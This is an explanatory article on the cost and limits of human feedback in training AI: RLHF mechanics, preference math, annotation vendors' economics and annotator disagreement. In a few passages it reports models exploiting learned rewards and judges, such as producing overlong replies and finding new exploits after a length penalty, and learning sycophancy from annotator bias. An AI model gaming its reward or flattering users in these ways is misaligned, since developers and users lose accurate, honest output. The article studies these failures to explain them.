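# Human feedback as a bottleneck in AI: what it costs to train and oversee AI systems with people in the loop

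## Where human judgement enters the training and use of AI

Human feedback means any judgement by a person that developers use to train or correct an AI system, such as a comparison of two answers, a rating, a correction or a rule for grading. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learn to predict text from very large collections of it. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. The next stage, post-training, shapes how the model behaves and has traditionally relied on people. Once the model is in use, developers and users again need people to approve its actions and check its results.

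People disagree about whether this dependence holds AI back. A bottleneck is the input that limits the output of a process, so adding more of the other inputs gains little. If human judgement is the bottleneck in AI, extra computing power will buy less than its price suggests until developers find more judgement or a substitute for it. Human judgement may well be a bottleneck at some stages and not at others, because the people involved do quite different work at each stage.

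### The stages of human input

The most direct way to show a model what to do is to write example answers. Developers pay annotators to write, compare or grade answers. In supervised fine-tuning, annotators write the reply a good assistant would give to each prompt, and the model trains on these examples. Meta's team stopped at 27,540 examples for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). Models now write most such examples. In *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert still sees a need for human data on novel tasks, and his current example is knowledge work such as healthcare and law.

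Annotators also compare two or more answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. The developer turns these preference comparisons into a training signal using the method described below.

A newer kind of work is building tasks for models to practise on. An RL task pairs a prompt with a grader, often in a simulated working environment. Some graders are automatic checks, such as unit tests for code, but a person usually has to decide what counts as a pass. For *ARISE-RL* (2026), six specialists in travel planning and research writing wrote the grading rules, each of which had to be a single assertion that someone could verify on its own. Models can draft tasks too. In *GRADUS* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 generated exam tasks for agents and an automatic loop filtered them. Two annotators then reviewed the remaining 137 tasks. Both accepted 121, so roughly one in nine lacked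 approval from at least one annotator.

Testing finished models requires people who know the subject. Google DeepMind's team thanked specialists in ten fields for making *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, possible, although the team also used Gemini models for coding and editing. Specialists do not always agree on what a good answer contains. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people trained in grading business-school cases each wrote a marking scheme for every question. The schemes averaged 10.7 criteria, with a mean difference of 3.6 between any two graders, and the human scores on one case ranged from 0% to 100%.

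The remaining human work comes after a model is released. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages, as well as answer questions. Many products require a person to approve risky steps before the agent takes them, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. When the agent has finished, somebody still has to verify the work, which means checking whether it is correct and does what the user wanted. An agent leaves far more to read than a chatbot's paragraph, which may take only a moment to check. The annotators who judged coding agents for *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had to work through long execution traces, the step-by-step records of what each agent did.

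### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a number called the reward, and changes so as to earn more of it. In a video game, the program supplies this score. No formula supplies one for a helpful answer or a graceful backflip, and the method needs too many attempts for a person to score them all. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, worked with systems that needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and called direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive". They instead trained a second model to predict the human judgement and used its predictions as the reward, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was therefore intended from the start to reduce the amount of human judgement needed for training.

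OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose language model with InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from the company's earlier model GPT-3 and trained it in three steps. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test.

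| Step | Training prompts | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | Wrote an example answer to each |
| Reward model | 33,207 | Ranked four to nine model answers to each |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing: the reward model scored the answers |

The 12,725 figure overstates how much people wrote, because the team made several training examples from a single instruction by reshuffling the sample questions and answers inside it. The rankings also contain many more comparisons than the 33,207 figure suggests. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the total was between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. But pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

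The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. To connect that number with human choices, Ouyang and colleagues, like Christiano and colleagues before them, used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or a 73% chance that a judge will prefer A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores does not change the probability. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings estimating the chance that one beats the other.

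During training, the developer knows which answer the annotator chose and adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives the recorded choices a higher probability. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Choosing B moves the two scores closer together by much more than choosing A moves them apart. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation rather than a law of nature. People misclick and change their minds, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one response in ten was random.

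In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the language model shifts towards answers that score well. It does not maximise the score alone. For each answer the quantity to maximise is

r − β × log(probability under the current model / probability under the starting model)

where the developer sets β. The second term is a charge for drifting. If β is 0.1 and the current model is 20 times as likely as the starting model to produce some answer, the charge is 0.1 × log 20, or 0.3, and an answer with a reward of 2 counts as 1.7. The charge is there because the reward model is only an imitation of a judge. Left free, the language model would move towards whatever the imitation overrates.

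The results made the recipe standard. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues stress that these preferences came from a particular group. The training annotators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

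Training recipes have since grown longer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the change. One step was Tülu 3, an open model from 2024 that used about a million examples, most of them machine-written. In 2026, developers often train separate specialist models and merge them. Much of the newer work is reinforcement learning in which automatic checks score the model's outputs. People outside the companies don't know how much of the comparison data behind the leading models still comes from humans.

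### Why people compare answers when they could write them

Recognising good work is usually easier than producing it. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human comparisons. Nobody could have demonstrated the movement with the robot's joints or knew how to write a scoring formula for it, but anyone could watch two clips and pick the better attempt. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers also found that, in some settings, people gave comparisons more easily than absolute scores. Comparison also suits questions with no right answer. Lambert's example, in *Lecture 8* of the same course, is deciding which of two short poems about a goldfish is better.

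When Meta's team examined 180 examples for Llama 2, the model's own answers were often competitive with those the annotators had written by hand. The model would have learned little from more handwritten answers. It could still learn from comparisons, because an annotator only has to notice which of two good answers is better. The team moved its annotators to comparing answers and went on to collect more than 1.4 million comparisons.

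Comparing two answers side by side does not help an annotator who cannot tell a correct proof from a plausible one, and close pairs are hard for everyone to judge. Llama 2's reward model for helpfulness matched the annotators' choice on 81% of pairs where they had marked one answer as significantly better, but on only 55% where the difference was negligible, which is little better than chance.

### Why comparisons should come from the current model

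A reward model is most reliable on answers that resemble those it was trained on. As the language model trains, its writing changes, and the reward model has to score text unlike anything it has seen. Errors on that text matter more than ordinary errors because training pushes the language model towards high scores, including those given by mistake. Christiano and colleagues saw this in their early experiments and kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained, which stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

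Meta's team did the same on a larger scale for Llama 2. Annotators delivered comparisons in weekly batches, and the team collected new ones on the latest version of the model before each round of tuning, because the reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of tuning, each with new comparisons. Meta gave annotators harder prompts as the model improved.

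A developer may not be able to avoid this by collecting an enormous set of comparisons at the outset. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a mathematical reason. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences perfectly has to compromise, and it fits best on the kinds of answers most common in its training data. Once the language model's answers have shifted, that compromise is the wrong one, even with unlimited comparisons from the old distribution, so the old feedback becomes less useful. It may be possible to slow this loss. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), researchers kept adapting an old reward model to the newest answers during training, and the language model learned faster.

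The rule has exceptions. The experiments in *InCo-DPO* (2025) trained models directly on preference pairs, with an automatic scorer in place of human judges. A lightly trained 7-billion-parameter model learned more from pairs written by a much stronger model than from its own, while models that had already been through instruction training learned more from their own. A weak model may gain more from good examples than it loses from their unfamiliarity. Llama 2's reward models were also trained partly on public comparisons of other models' answers, without visible harm. The evidence favours fresh comparisons most clearly for models that are already well trained, which are the ones developers now spend most on improving. Even so, in the textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert concedes that the need for them is "not well documented" and infers it partly from what the large companies do.

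### Expensive, slow or limiting

People often argue that human feedback is a bottleneck by citing evidence that it is expensive or takes days or weeks to arrive. It is a bottleneck only if the system would improve little when developers added more of everything else and kept the feedback fixed. Feedback can be expensive, slow or a bottleneck without being either of the other two.

Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of comparison data never reaches a final model, because few organisations have the staff and experience to make full use of it. A team that spends heavily on feedback but lacks that staff and experience would mostly increase the waste by buying twice as much.

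InstructGPT's two main training runs used about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for GPT-3. Data collection and computing together cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3, yet they did more for users than a hundredfold increase in model size. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending on this kind of training was more cost-effective than spending on larger models, at least for their customers' prompts. This is good evidence that feedback was scarce in 2022, when GPT-3 had received none, but weaker evidence about the value of giving more feedback to a model that has already had some.

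To see what later batches of feedback add, one has to vary the amount and compare the results, as Meta's team did with Llama 2. The accuracy of its reward models was still rising after more than a million comparisons, so more labels would probably have helped. But larger reward models also did better on the same number of labels. On these figures, feedback was not a bottleneck in the strict sense, because it was not the only input worth increasing.

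Human feedback can be scarce even when it costs almost nothing. The six specialists who wrote the grading rules for ARISE-RL were colleagues who took no outside payment. Doubling the number of rules would have required more such colleagues or more of their time, which extra computing power can't supply.

Delay matters when the rest of the process has to wait. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by letting the agent keep practising while people compared clips, and feeding each new judgement into the reward model as it arrived. This is harder for a developer that needs comparisons on its newest model, because it cannot order them until that model exists, and a typical contract delivers them over about six weeks. Approvals can also hold up work, on a much smaller scale. Checking an agent's request may cost a few pence of the user's time, but if the agent stops at eleven at night and the user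 doesn't see the request until eight the next morning, the task is delayed by nine hours.

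## What human feedback costs

Most AI developers buy human judgement from a data vendor, a company that recruits annotators, manages them and delivers finished labels. Besides the time annotators spend comparing answers, the price covers finding, testing and training them, checking their work, the labels that turn out to be unusable, and the vendor's margin. Developers also lose time waiting for the labels, which the price doesn't include.

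### A six-week contract

In one example from Lambert, a developer pays about $500,000 for six weeks of preference comparisons, a small contract for this industry. Contracts can be hard to get because vendors cannot always find enough annotators to meet demand, and they favour buyers with big budgets or well-known names. They often discount the first batches to win a new customer. Lambert also reports that vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

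Buyer and vendor then agree on the instructions. These are long because they have to cover awkward cases, such as when one answer is more accurate and the other is easier to follow. Somebody has to pay for the time annotators spend learning them. Mercor, a vendor that recruits professionals such as doctors and lawyers, mostly uses hourly contracts. On its *Contracts* page, Mercor tells workers to log meetings and required training as well as tasks. It counts its own webinars and approved meetings as paid work, although these produce no labels.

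Developers have to set dates for feedback collection early, because annotators who can judge mathematics or code may need to be booked weeks ahead, and vendors schedule them much as AI companies schedule computing time. If the new model is two weeks late, the annotators may have moved on to another customer's project. The developer can keep the original dates by using its older model, but it then collects comparisons on a model it is about to replace.

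Labels arrive in weekly batches. The developer spends the first weeks on calibration, finding where annotators have misunderstood the instructions and sending corrections. Lambert expects developers to throw away a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. The developer hopes to see its model improving by the fourth or fifth week, which requires software that can train on each new batch straight away. Without that software, the developer can't tell the vendor what to change until the contract has nearly ended.

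Lambert's own first data purchase, at the AI company Hugging Face, went badly. According to *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an earlier article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, the team was not ready to turn the data into meaningful gains on its tests. In the last weeks, it had to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in because the contract was still running.

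Quality control may be the hardest part of human feedback to buy. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research group Epoch AI about the market in RL tasks, where vendors face much the same difficulty as they do with comparisons. One founder said that finding experts "isn't that hard", but that managing them and checking their work is. A researcher at a newer AI company asked how a buyer can be sure that contractors aren't using a language model. If they are, the buyer has paid a professional's rate for text it could have generated itself. Mercor uses time-tracking software that may take screenshots to confirm that people are working. Screenshots can't show whether a person's judgement was good, and checking that usually means paying a second person to look at the same item.

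### From crowd workers to experts

Annotation used to be very cheap. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025) recounts that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an early website for small online jobs, earned pennies for labelling pictures of dogs and cats. The vendor Scale AI later organised hundreds of thousands of people around the world, some of whom drew boxes around stop signs to train self-driving cars. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* describes the typical early contractor as someone in a poor country doing fairly simple work.

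Chatbots needed different annotators, because judging medical advice takes medical training that recognising a dog does not. Surge AI, which became Scale's main rival in supplying ratings of chatbot answers, paid around $30 an hour. More recently, according to the blog beSpacific, a recruiter offered copywriters $45 an hour or more. Mercor's experts earn more than $85 an hour on average, according to *Mercor*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies.

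Mercor began in 2023 as a largely automated staffing agency. In early 2024, when AI companies wanted to teach their models to code, Scale asked it for 1,200 software engineers. The engineers began complaining about missed pay, and Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, decided to bypass Scale and work directly with AI companies.

The $30 and $85 rates were paid to different people for different work, so the gap between them does not show that the same judgement has become more expensive. Workers may also take home less than the quoted rates. Scale and Surge both face lawsuits in California over unpaid wages.

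The time each item takes has risen much more than the hourly rate. Even at $85 an hour, one of the quick video comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected in 2017 would cost about 12 cents. Dzieza and Field report that people often spend ten hours or more refining a single grading rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer. At the same rate, ten hours comes to $850 in pay, before any vendor markup. Such a rubric takes thousands of times longer to make than one of those comparisons, but a developer can use it to score many attempts by a model.

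### How much reaches the annotators

The vendor Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's July 2026 article *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Gross revenue is everything that customers pay, before Mercor pays its contractors. About 91% of the $614 million came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

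The contractors get about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a summary of the same reporting for the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Sacra similarly puts the contractors' share at 60–70%. On these figures, the contractors received around $410 million in the half-year and Mercor kept around $200 million.

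At $85 an hour, $410 million pays for about 4.8 million hours, the working time of roughly 4,600 full-time employees over six months. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, counts more than five million experts in Mercor's network, so the average member did about an hour of paid work in half a year. Sacra counts just over 30,000 contractors active in a given week. The size of the network is therefore a poor measure of how much judgement a developer can buy. Far fewer members are qualified for a given project, free that month and willing to work carefully.

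Mercor's share pays for recruitment, screening and management. Applicants take a 20-minute video interview with an AI system. Foody says the company spends three times as much on inference, the computing used to run AI models, as on employees' salaries. The screening has had failures. Sacra cites reports of manipulated bonus payments and of suspected North Korean infiltration of the network.

Developers can avoid the vendor's margin by building their own teams, though they then have to do the recruiting and checking themselves. A founder told Barber and Denain that developers were doing "substantially more" of this. Working in-house also keeps a developer's training priorities secret, which is expensive to arrange with a vendor. Two founders independently said that RL tasks cost four to five times as much when the vendor sells them to only one customer.

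These figures allow an estimate of the price of a usable hour in Lambert's $500,000 contract. If the vendor keeps a third, the annotators earn $85 an hour, and the developer throws away the first two of six equal batches, the annotators work about 3,900 hours and the developer keeps the results of 2,600. Each usable hour then costs the developer about $190, less than half of which goes to the annotator. If annotators earn $30 an hour instead, a usable hour costs about $68. The two discarded batches are a guess, because Lambert does not say how much buyers discard. With only one discarded, the expert's usable hour costs about $153. These estimates exclude the developer's own staff and the computing needed to test each delivery.

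### Estimates of total spending

Dzieza and Field write that there are no good statistics on the industry's total spending, but they report rough estimates from investors and insiders that AI companies were spending over $10 billion on training data in 2025. About five companies accounted for the vast majority of that. A later estimate, in dePue's *A Stargate for Data* (2026), is lower, at roughly $7 billion a year for all vendors together, even though the market was growing fast in between.

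| Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $1.9 billion | 2024 | Reported revenue of Scale and Surge |
| Over $10 billion | 2025 | AI companies' spending on data, as estimated by investors and insiders (Dzieza and Field) |
| About $3 billion a year | First half of 2026 | Annualised revenue of Mercor and Handshake |
| About $7 billion a year | 2026 | All vendors, without AI companies' internal work (dePue) |

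The estimates probably differ partly because they cover different spending. dePue leaves out what AI companies spend on their own data teams, while the insiders may have included it. The insiders may also have included payments for existing material not made for training, such as archives and private datasets. Neither estimate comes with a published method, so we can't confirm this.

Another source of confusion is annualised revenue, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. For a company growing as fast as Mercor, this is much higher than what customers paid over the year. Sacra puts Mercor's annualised revenue at $760 million at the end of 2025, but The Information's figures imply that the company took in only about $360 million during that year. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that the annualised figure had passed $2 billion by June 2026, and Sacra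 estimates $3 billion for October. Adding up such figures for several vendors can easily overstate a year's spending by a factor of two.

Vendors also buy from each other. When Scale obtained engineers through Mercor in 2024, it passed part of what an AI company paid it on to Mercor, so adding the two vendors' revenues would count the same work twice. Some revenue is unrelated to the leading AI companies, such as Scale's revenue from software applications and government customers.

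The vendors' reported revenues fit dePue's figure better. Mercor's revenue had reached about $2 billion a year by mid-2026. Handshake, a careers site for graduates that moved into AI training in 2025, had annualised revenue of nearly $1 billion from that work, according to The Information. Scale reportedly expected $2 billion for 2025, and Surge took in more than $1 billion in 2024. These figures add up to about $6 billion, though they come from different years and leave out smaller vendors. For 2025 alone, the known vendors' revenues are several billion dollars short of $10 billion. The $10 billion estimate could still be right if in-house teams and licensed data account for the rest, but it is too high as a measure of what AI companies paid vendors for human work.

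### Does human data cost more than computing?

A common argument that human feedback is a bottleneck relies on Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They estimated the 2024 revenue of the main labelling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, and the cost of the computing used to train six leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The estimated labelling revenue was 3.1 times the estimated computing cost. Zhu and Kang concluded that high-quality human data would be the bottleneck for AI progress if the trend continued.

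The two totals cover very different things. The first covers everything the vendors sold, including sales to customers outside AI research and to AI companies working on models they never released. The second covers only the final training runs of six models. It leaves out failed runs, experiments and every other model trained that year. None of the six is a Google model, although Google was a longstanding Scale customer. Zhu and Kang say in their notes that they count only the final runs, but people repeat the headline ratio without the notes.

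Some of the errors work in the other direction, because vendor revenue leaves out smaller vendors and annotators whom AI companies employ directly. These gaps are probably much smaller than the missing computing. Scale and Surge took in about $1.9 billion in 2024, and dividing that by 3.1 gives roughly $600 million for the computing, or $100 million a model. Leading AI companies spend many times that on research computing in a year.

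Zhu and Kang also found that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the first figure largely to Mercor and don't expect such growth to continue. The figure seems too high to describe the whole market. If vendors took in about $1.9 billion in 2024, 88-fold growth would mean that they took in only about $22 million in 2023, when Meta alone was collecting more than a million comparisons for Llama 2. Sacra estimates that Mercor grew from $1 million a year to $34.6 million over the same period, but that increase is only about 2% of a $1.9 billion market. The 88-fold figure may come from something like averaging the companies' separate growth rates, which could give a very high result because of one tiny company.

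The same article has two case studies that avoid the mismatch by looking at single models. MiniMax-M1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, practised on about 140,000 samples in a training run that cost $500,000 in computing. MiniMax did not say what the samples cost. Zhu and Kang assumed $100 each, as if people had labelled them all, which gives $14 million, or 28 times the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used 600 samples and $360 of computing. The results depend heavily on the assumed price:

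| Price per sample | MiniMax-M1 samples | Multiple of computing | SkyRL-SQL samples | Multiple of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $14 million | 28 | $60,000 | 167 |
| $10 | $1.4 million | 2.8 | $6,000 | 17 |
| $1 | $140,000 | 0.28 | $600 | 1.7 |

Zhu and Kang tested the $10 row themselves and noted that data still costs more. At $1 a sample, data costs less for MiniMax-M1, and the two costs are equal at about $3.57. For an expert on $85 an hour, $100 covers 70 minutes of work, $10 covers seven minutes and $1 covers 42 seconds. Writing a new problem with a checked solution could easily take 70 minutes, while picking an existing problem with a known answer could take less than a minute. MiniMax stresses "carefully selected" data in its report, which sounds more like picking existing problems, so $100 is probably too high for many of the 140,000 samples.

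For SkyRL-SQL, data costs more than computing at all three prices. This is weak evidence about leading AI companies, because the experiment was very small, with only $360 of computing. But it shows that a small team adapting a model to a narrow task may well spend more on labels than on computing.

A more basic objection is that a final training run is a small part of what an AI company spends on computing. Epoch AI estimates from MiniMax's published accounts that the company spent $142 million on research computing in the first nine months of 2025, 284 times the cost of the MiniMax-M1 run. Even if MiniMax had paid the full $14 million for its samples, they would have cost a tenth as much as the computing, and at $10 a sample, a hundredth.

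Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, lists annotation separately in its accounts, which allows a direct check. In *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You*, Nuefunnel reads the company's prospectus as showing that annotation made up about 6–7% of research and development costs and computing about 70%, or roughly ten times as much. The company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives research and development costs of 1.59 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, so a share of 6–7% would be around 100 million yuan, or $14 million. Nuefunnel was surprised that the share was so low, and suggests that Zhipu uses a lot of machine-written data, pays low Chinese wages, or both. An American company hiring doctors and lawyers at $85 an hour might well spend a higher share on annotation.

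No American AI company publishes a comparable breakdown, but the available totals also suggest that human data costs far less than computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, roughly double the 2025 amount and well over twice dePue's estimate for all the world's data vendors combined. Anthropic's share-listing documents show $8.945 billion of computing and infrastructure costs in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the same six months, Mercor's sales to all makers of foundation models came to about $560 million, or 6% of Anthropic's figure. Anthropic's costs include running its models for customers, and Epoch AI estimates that research took about 60% of the company's computing spending in 2025. If that split still held in 2026,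 Mercor's sales to the whole industry were about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on research computing.

Human data can still be a substantial cost. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on simulated environments for reinforcement learning over the year from September 2025. This is about a quarter of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research computing in 2025, although much of the $1 billion would pay for software development rather than human judgement.

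Zhu and Kang's comparison is useful to someone who already has a training recipe and wants to know what one more model would cost. It is a poor guide to how AI companies divide their budgets, which go mostly to computing. Neither ratio can show whether human feedback is a bottleneck. A company may spend far less on labels than on computing because more labels would help little, or because it can't find more good ones to buy. A founder told Barber and Denain that the firm's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of making more tasks at the quality customers wanted, and Handshake's chief executive told Dzieza and Field that demand exceeded what the company could supply. Both companies sell data, so they have an interest in describing it as scarce.

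## Why more feedback does not always mean better training

Hiring more annotators may not produce a better model. Extra labels reliably correct for annotators accidentally clicking on the wrong answer, but they may not help when annotators want different things from an AI system, cannot tell which of two answers is better, or share a bias, such as a liking for long answers.

| Problem | Example | What more labels do |
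|---|---|---|
| Random error | A tired annotator clicks on the wrong answer | Average the errors out |
| Shared bias | Most annotators favour the longer answer | Measure the bias more precisely |
| Real disagreement | Annotators differ over whether a joke is offensive | Show how opinion divides, without settling whose view to follow |
| Work the judge cannot assess | An annotator compares two proofs without being able to follow either | Very little |

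### Random error

Suppose careful annotators would choose a new model's answer over an old model's 55% of the time. About 400 comparisons are enough to distinguish this from an even split with reasonable confidence, because the 5-point gap is then twice the standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the result).

Suppose annotators record the opposite of what they prefer with probability e. The new model then wins (1 − e) × 0.55 + e × 0.45 of the comparisons, which multiplies the gap by 1 − 2e. If e is 0.25, the model wins 52.5% and the gap halves. The chance variation hardly changes, because nearly even votes already vary about as much as they can. This variation falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels for the same confidence. When e is 0.25, that is four times as many, or 1,600.

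*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a similar rule for language models trained directly on preference pairs. Its upper limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one grows with 1/(1 − 2e) and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. The proof assumes a simplified model and random errors.

Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of e. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If independent random errors caused all of their disagreement, e would be about 0.16, and OpenAI could have compensated by buying about 2.2 times as many labels as it would have needed with perfect annotators.

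A common remedy is to have three people judge each pair and keep the majority verdict. The verdict is wrong when two or three of them err, which happens with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³. At e = 0.25, this is 0.156. The developer then needs only 2.1 times as many pairs as with perfect annotators but pays for three labels on each, so it buys 6.3 times as many labels in total.

| Error rate of one annotator | Labels needed, one per pair | Error rate of a three-way majority | Labels needed, three per pair |
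|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.6 times | 0.028 | 3.4 times |
| 0.25 | 4 times | 0.156 | 6.3 times |
| 0.40 | 25 times | 0.352 | 34 times |

When new pairs are cheap, it is therefore better to label them than to relabel old ones. A second label on an old pair can only correct an error, while a label on a new pair also adds a new prompt and two new answers. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) reports an experiment consistent with this. With a budget of 12,000 labels, models were trained either on 12,000 examples labelled once or on 4,000 examples labelled three times. Single labels gave better results on all four language tasks and with all three models tested. On detecting offensive language, for instance, the average score was 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with triple labels.

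The text in that experiment already existed, so each new example cost only its label. When new text also has to be paid for, majority voting at e = 0.25 becomes cheaper once a new pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as one judgement. Generating two more answers with the current model usually costs less than that. Paying a doctor to write a realistic case for the model to answer could easily cost more, in which case it makes sense to get several opinions on each case.

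### Biases that annotators share

Averaging labels reduces random errors because they point in different directions, but it does not remove biases that annotators share. Suppose 60% of annotators choose the longer of two answers although the shorter one is better. Paying for more labels then makes the result less accurate. A single label is right 40% of the time, a majority of three 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time.

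Lambert lists several biases in preference data. Annotators may judge an answer mostly by its opening, or favour length and tidy formatting. They may also reward sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with their stated beliefs rather than telling the truth.

Length is the easiest of these biases to correct, because a computer can count words. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) filter comparisons by differences in length and emoji count so that the reward model does not learn to rely on either. But correcting one bias can leave others for a model to exploit. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), researchers trained a model using a small language model as judge, and the trained model learned to write implausibly long replies. When they added a reward based on length, it found other ways to exploit the judge.

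Sycophancy is harder to filter out because the annotator may sincerely prefer the flattering answer. Someone who has just described a business plan may like being told it is brilliant. Lambert raises the possibility of having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers. The judge would then have less reason to favor agreement, but longer conversations would become impractical because the writer would have to wait for the judge to choose an answer before continuing.

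### Disagreement, and work the judge cannot assess

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Most of the requests were deliberately chosen to be borderline. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while people who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings on their own and 7% in combination. Annotators' traits therefore matter somewhat, but they are a poor predictor of how any one person will answer.

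Asking more people doesn't make such differences disappear. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier work in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings. More ratings do show more accurately how raters are split, which is valuable in testing. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that a reliable test may need far more than three ratings per item. For one dataset, the best number of ratings per item rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis allowed for each rater's habits across items.

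Ordinary RLHF can greatly exaggerate a split in people's preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If training reaches the best possible balance between reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, it multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the ratio of A's probability to B's grows by a factor of 58. A model that began by giving the two answers equally often would end up giving A 98% of the time.

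This is good if the question is factual and the 60% are right. If it is a matter of taste, 40% of users will nearly always get the answer they like less. Collecting a million more labels would measure the 60% more precisely but wouldn't change the result.

Another problem is that some annotators can't assess the work. Someone guessing between two proofs has an error rate close to 0.5, and the number of labels needed rises steeply near that point. At an error rate of 0.45 it is 100 times what perfect annotators would need, at 0.49 it is 2,500 times, and at exactly 0.5 no number is enough. People who can't follow a proof may also share a bias toward the one that sounds more confident, rather than guessing at random.

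Giving annotators better information and tools can help more than adding annotators. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators check preference pairs in three ways and trained a reward model on each set of results. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose by 0.4 points. That gain could be chance, since the three batches of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points to begin with. When annotators also had notes on what a good answer needed, the gain was 1.1 points. With the full procedure, which let them use search engines, run code and consult AI assistants, the gain was 3.2 points.

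### Whether annotators hold the preferences they report

Some answers may not reflect any settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that survey researchers have known since the 1960s that many people answer questions they have no opinion on, then answer differently months later. Other people form an opinion on the spot, so the wording of the question can sway them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF often treats both kinds of answer as genuine preferences.

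They looked for evidence in two datasets. In the first, PRISM, people scored chatbot answers out of 100, and some scored an identical exchange more than once. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. In 25 of these, they judged that the person had no real preference. One person, for example, gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello". In another 14, the person seemed to have applied different standards each time. A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because the person saw it as balanced once and evasive the next time.

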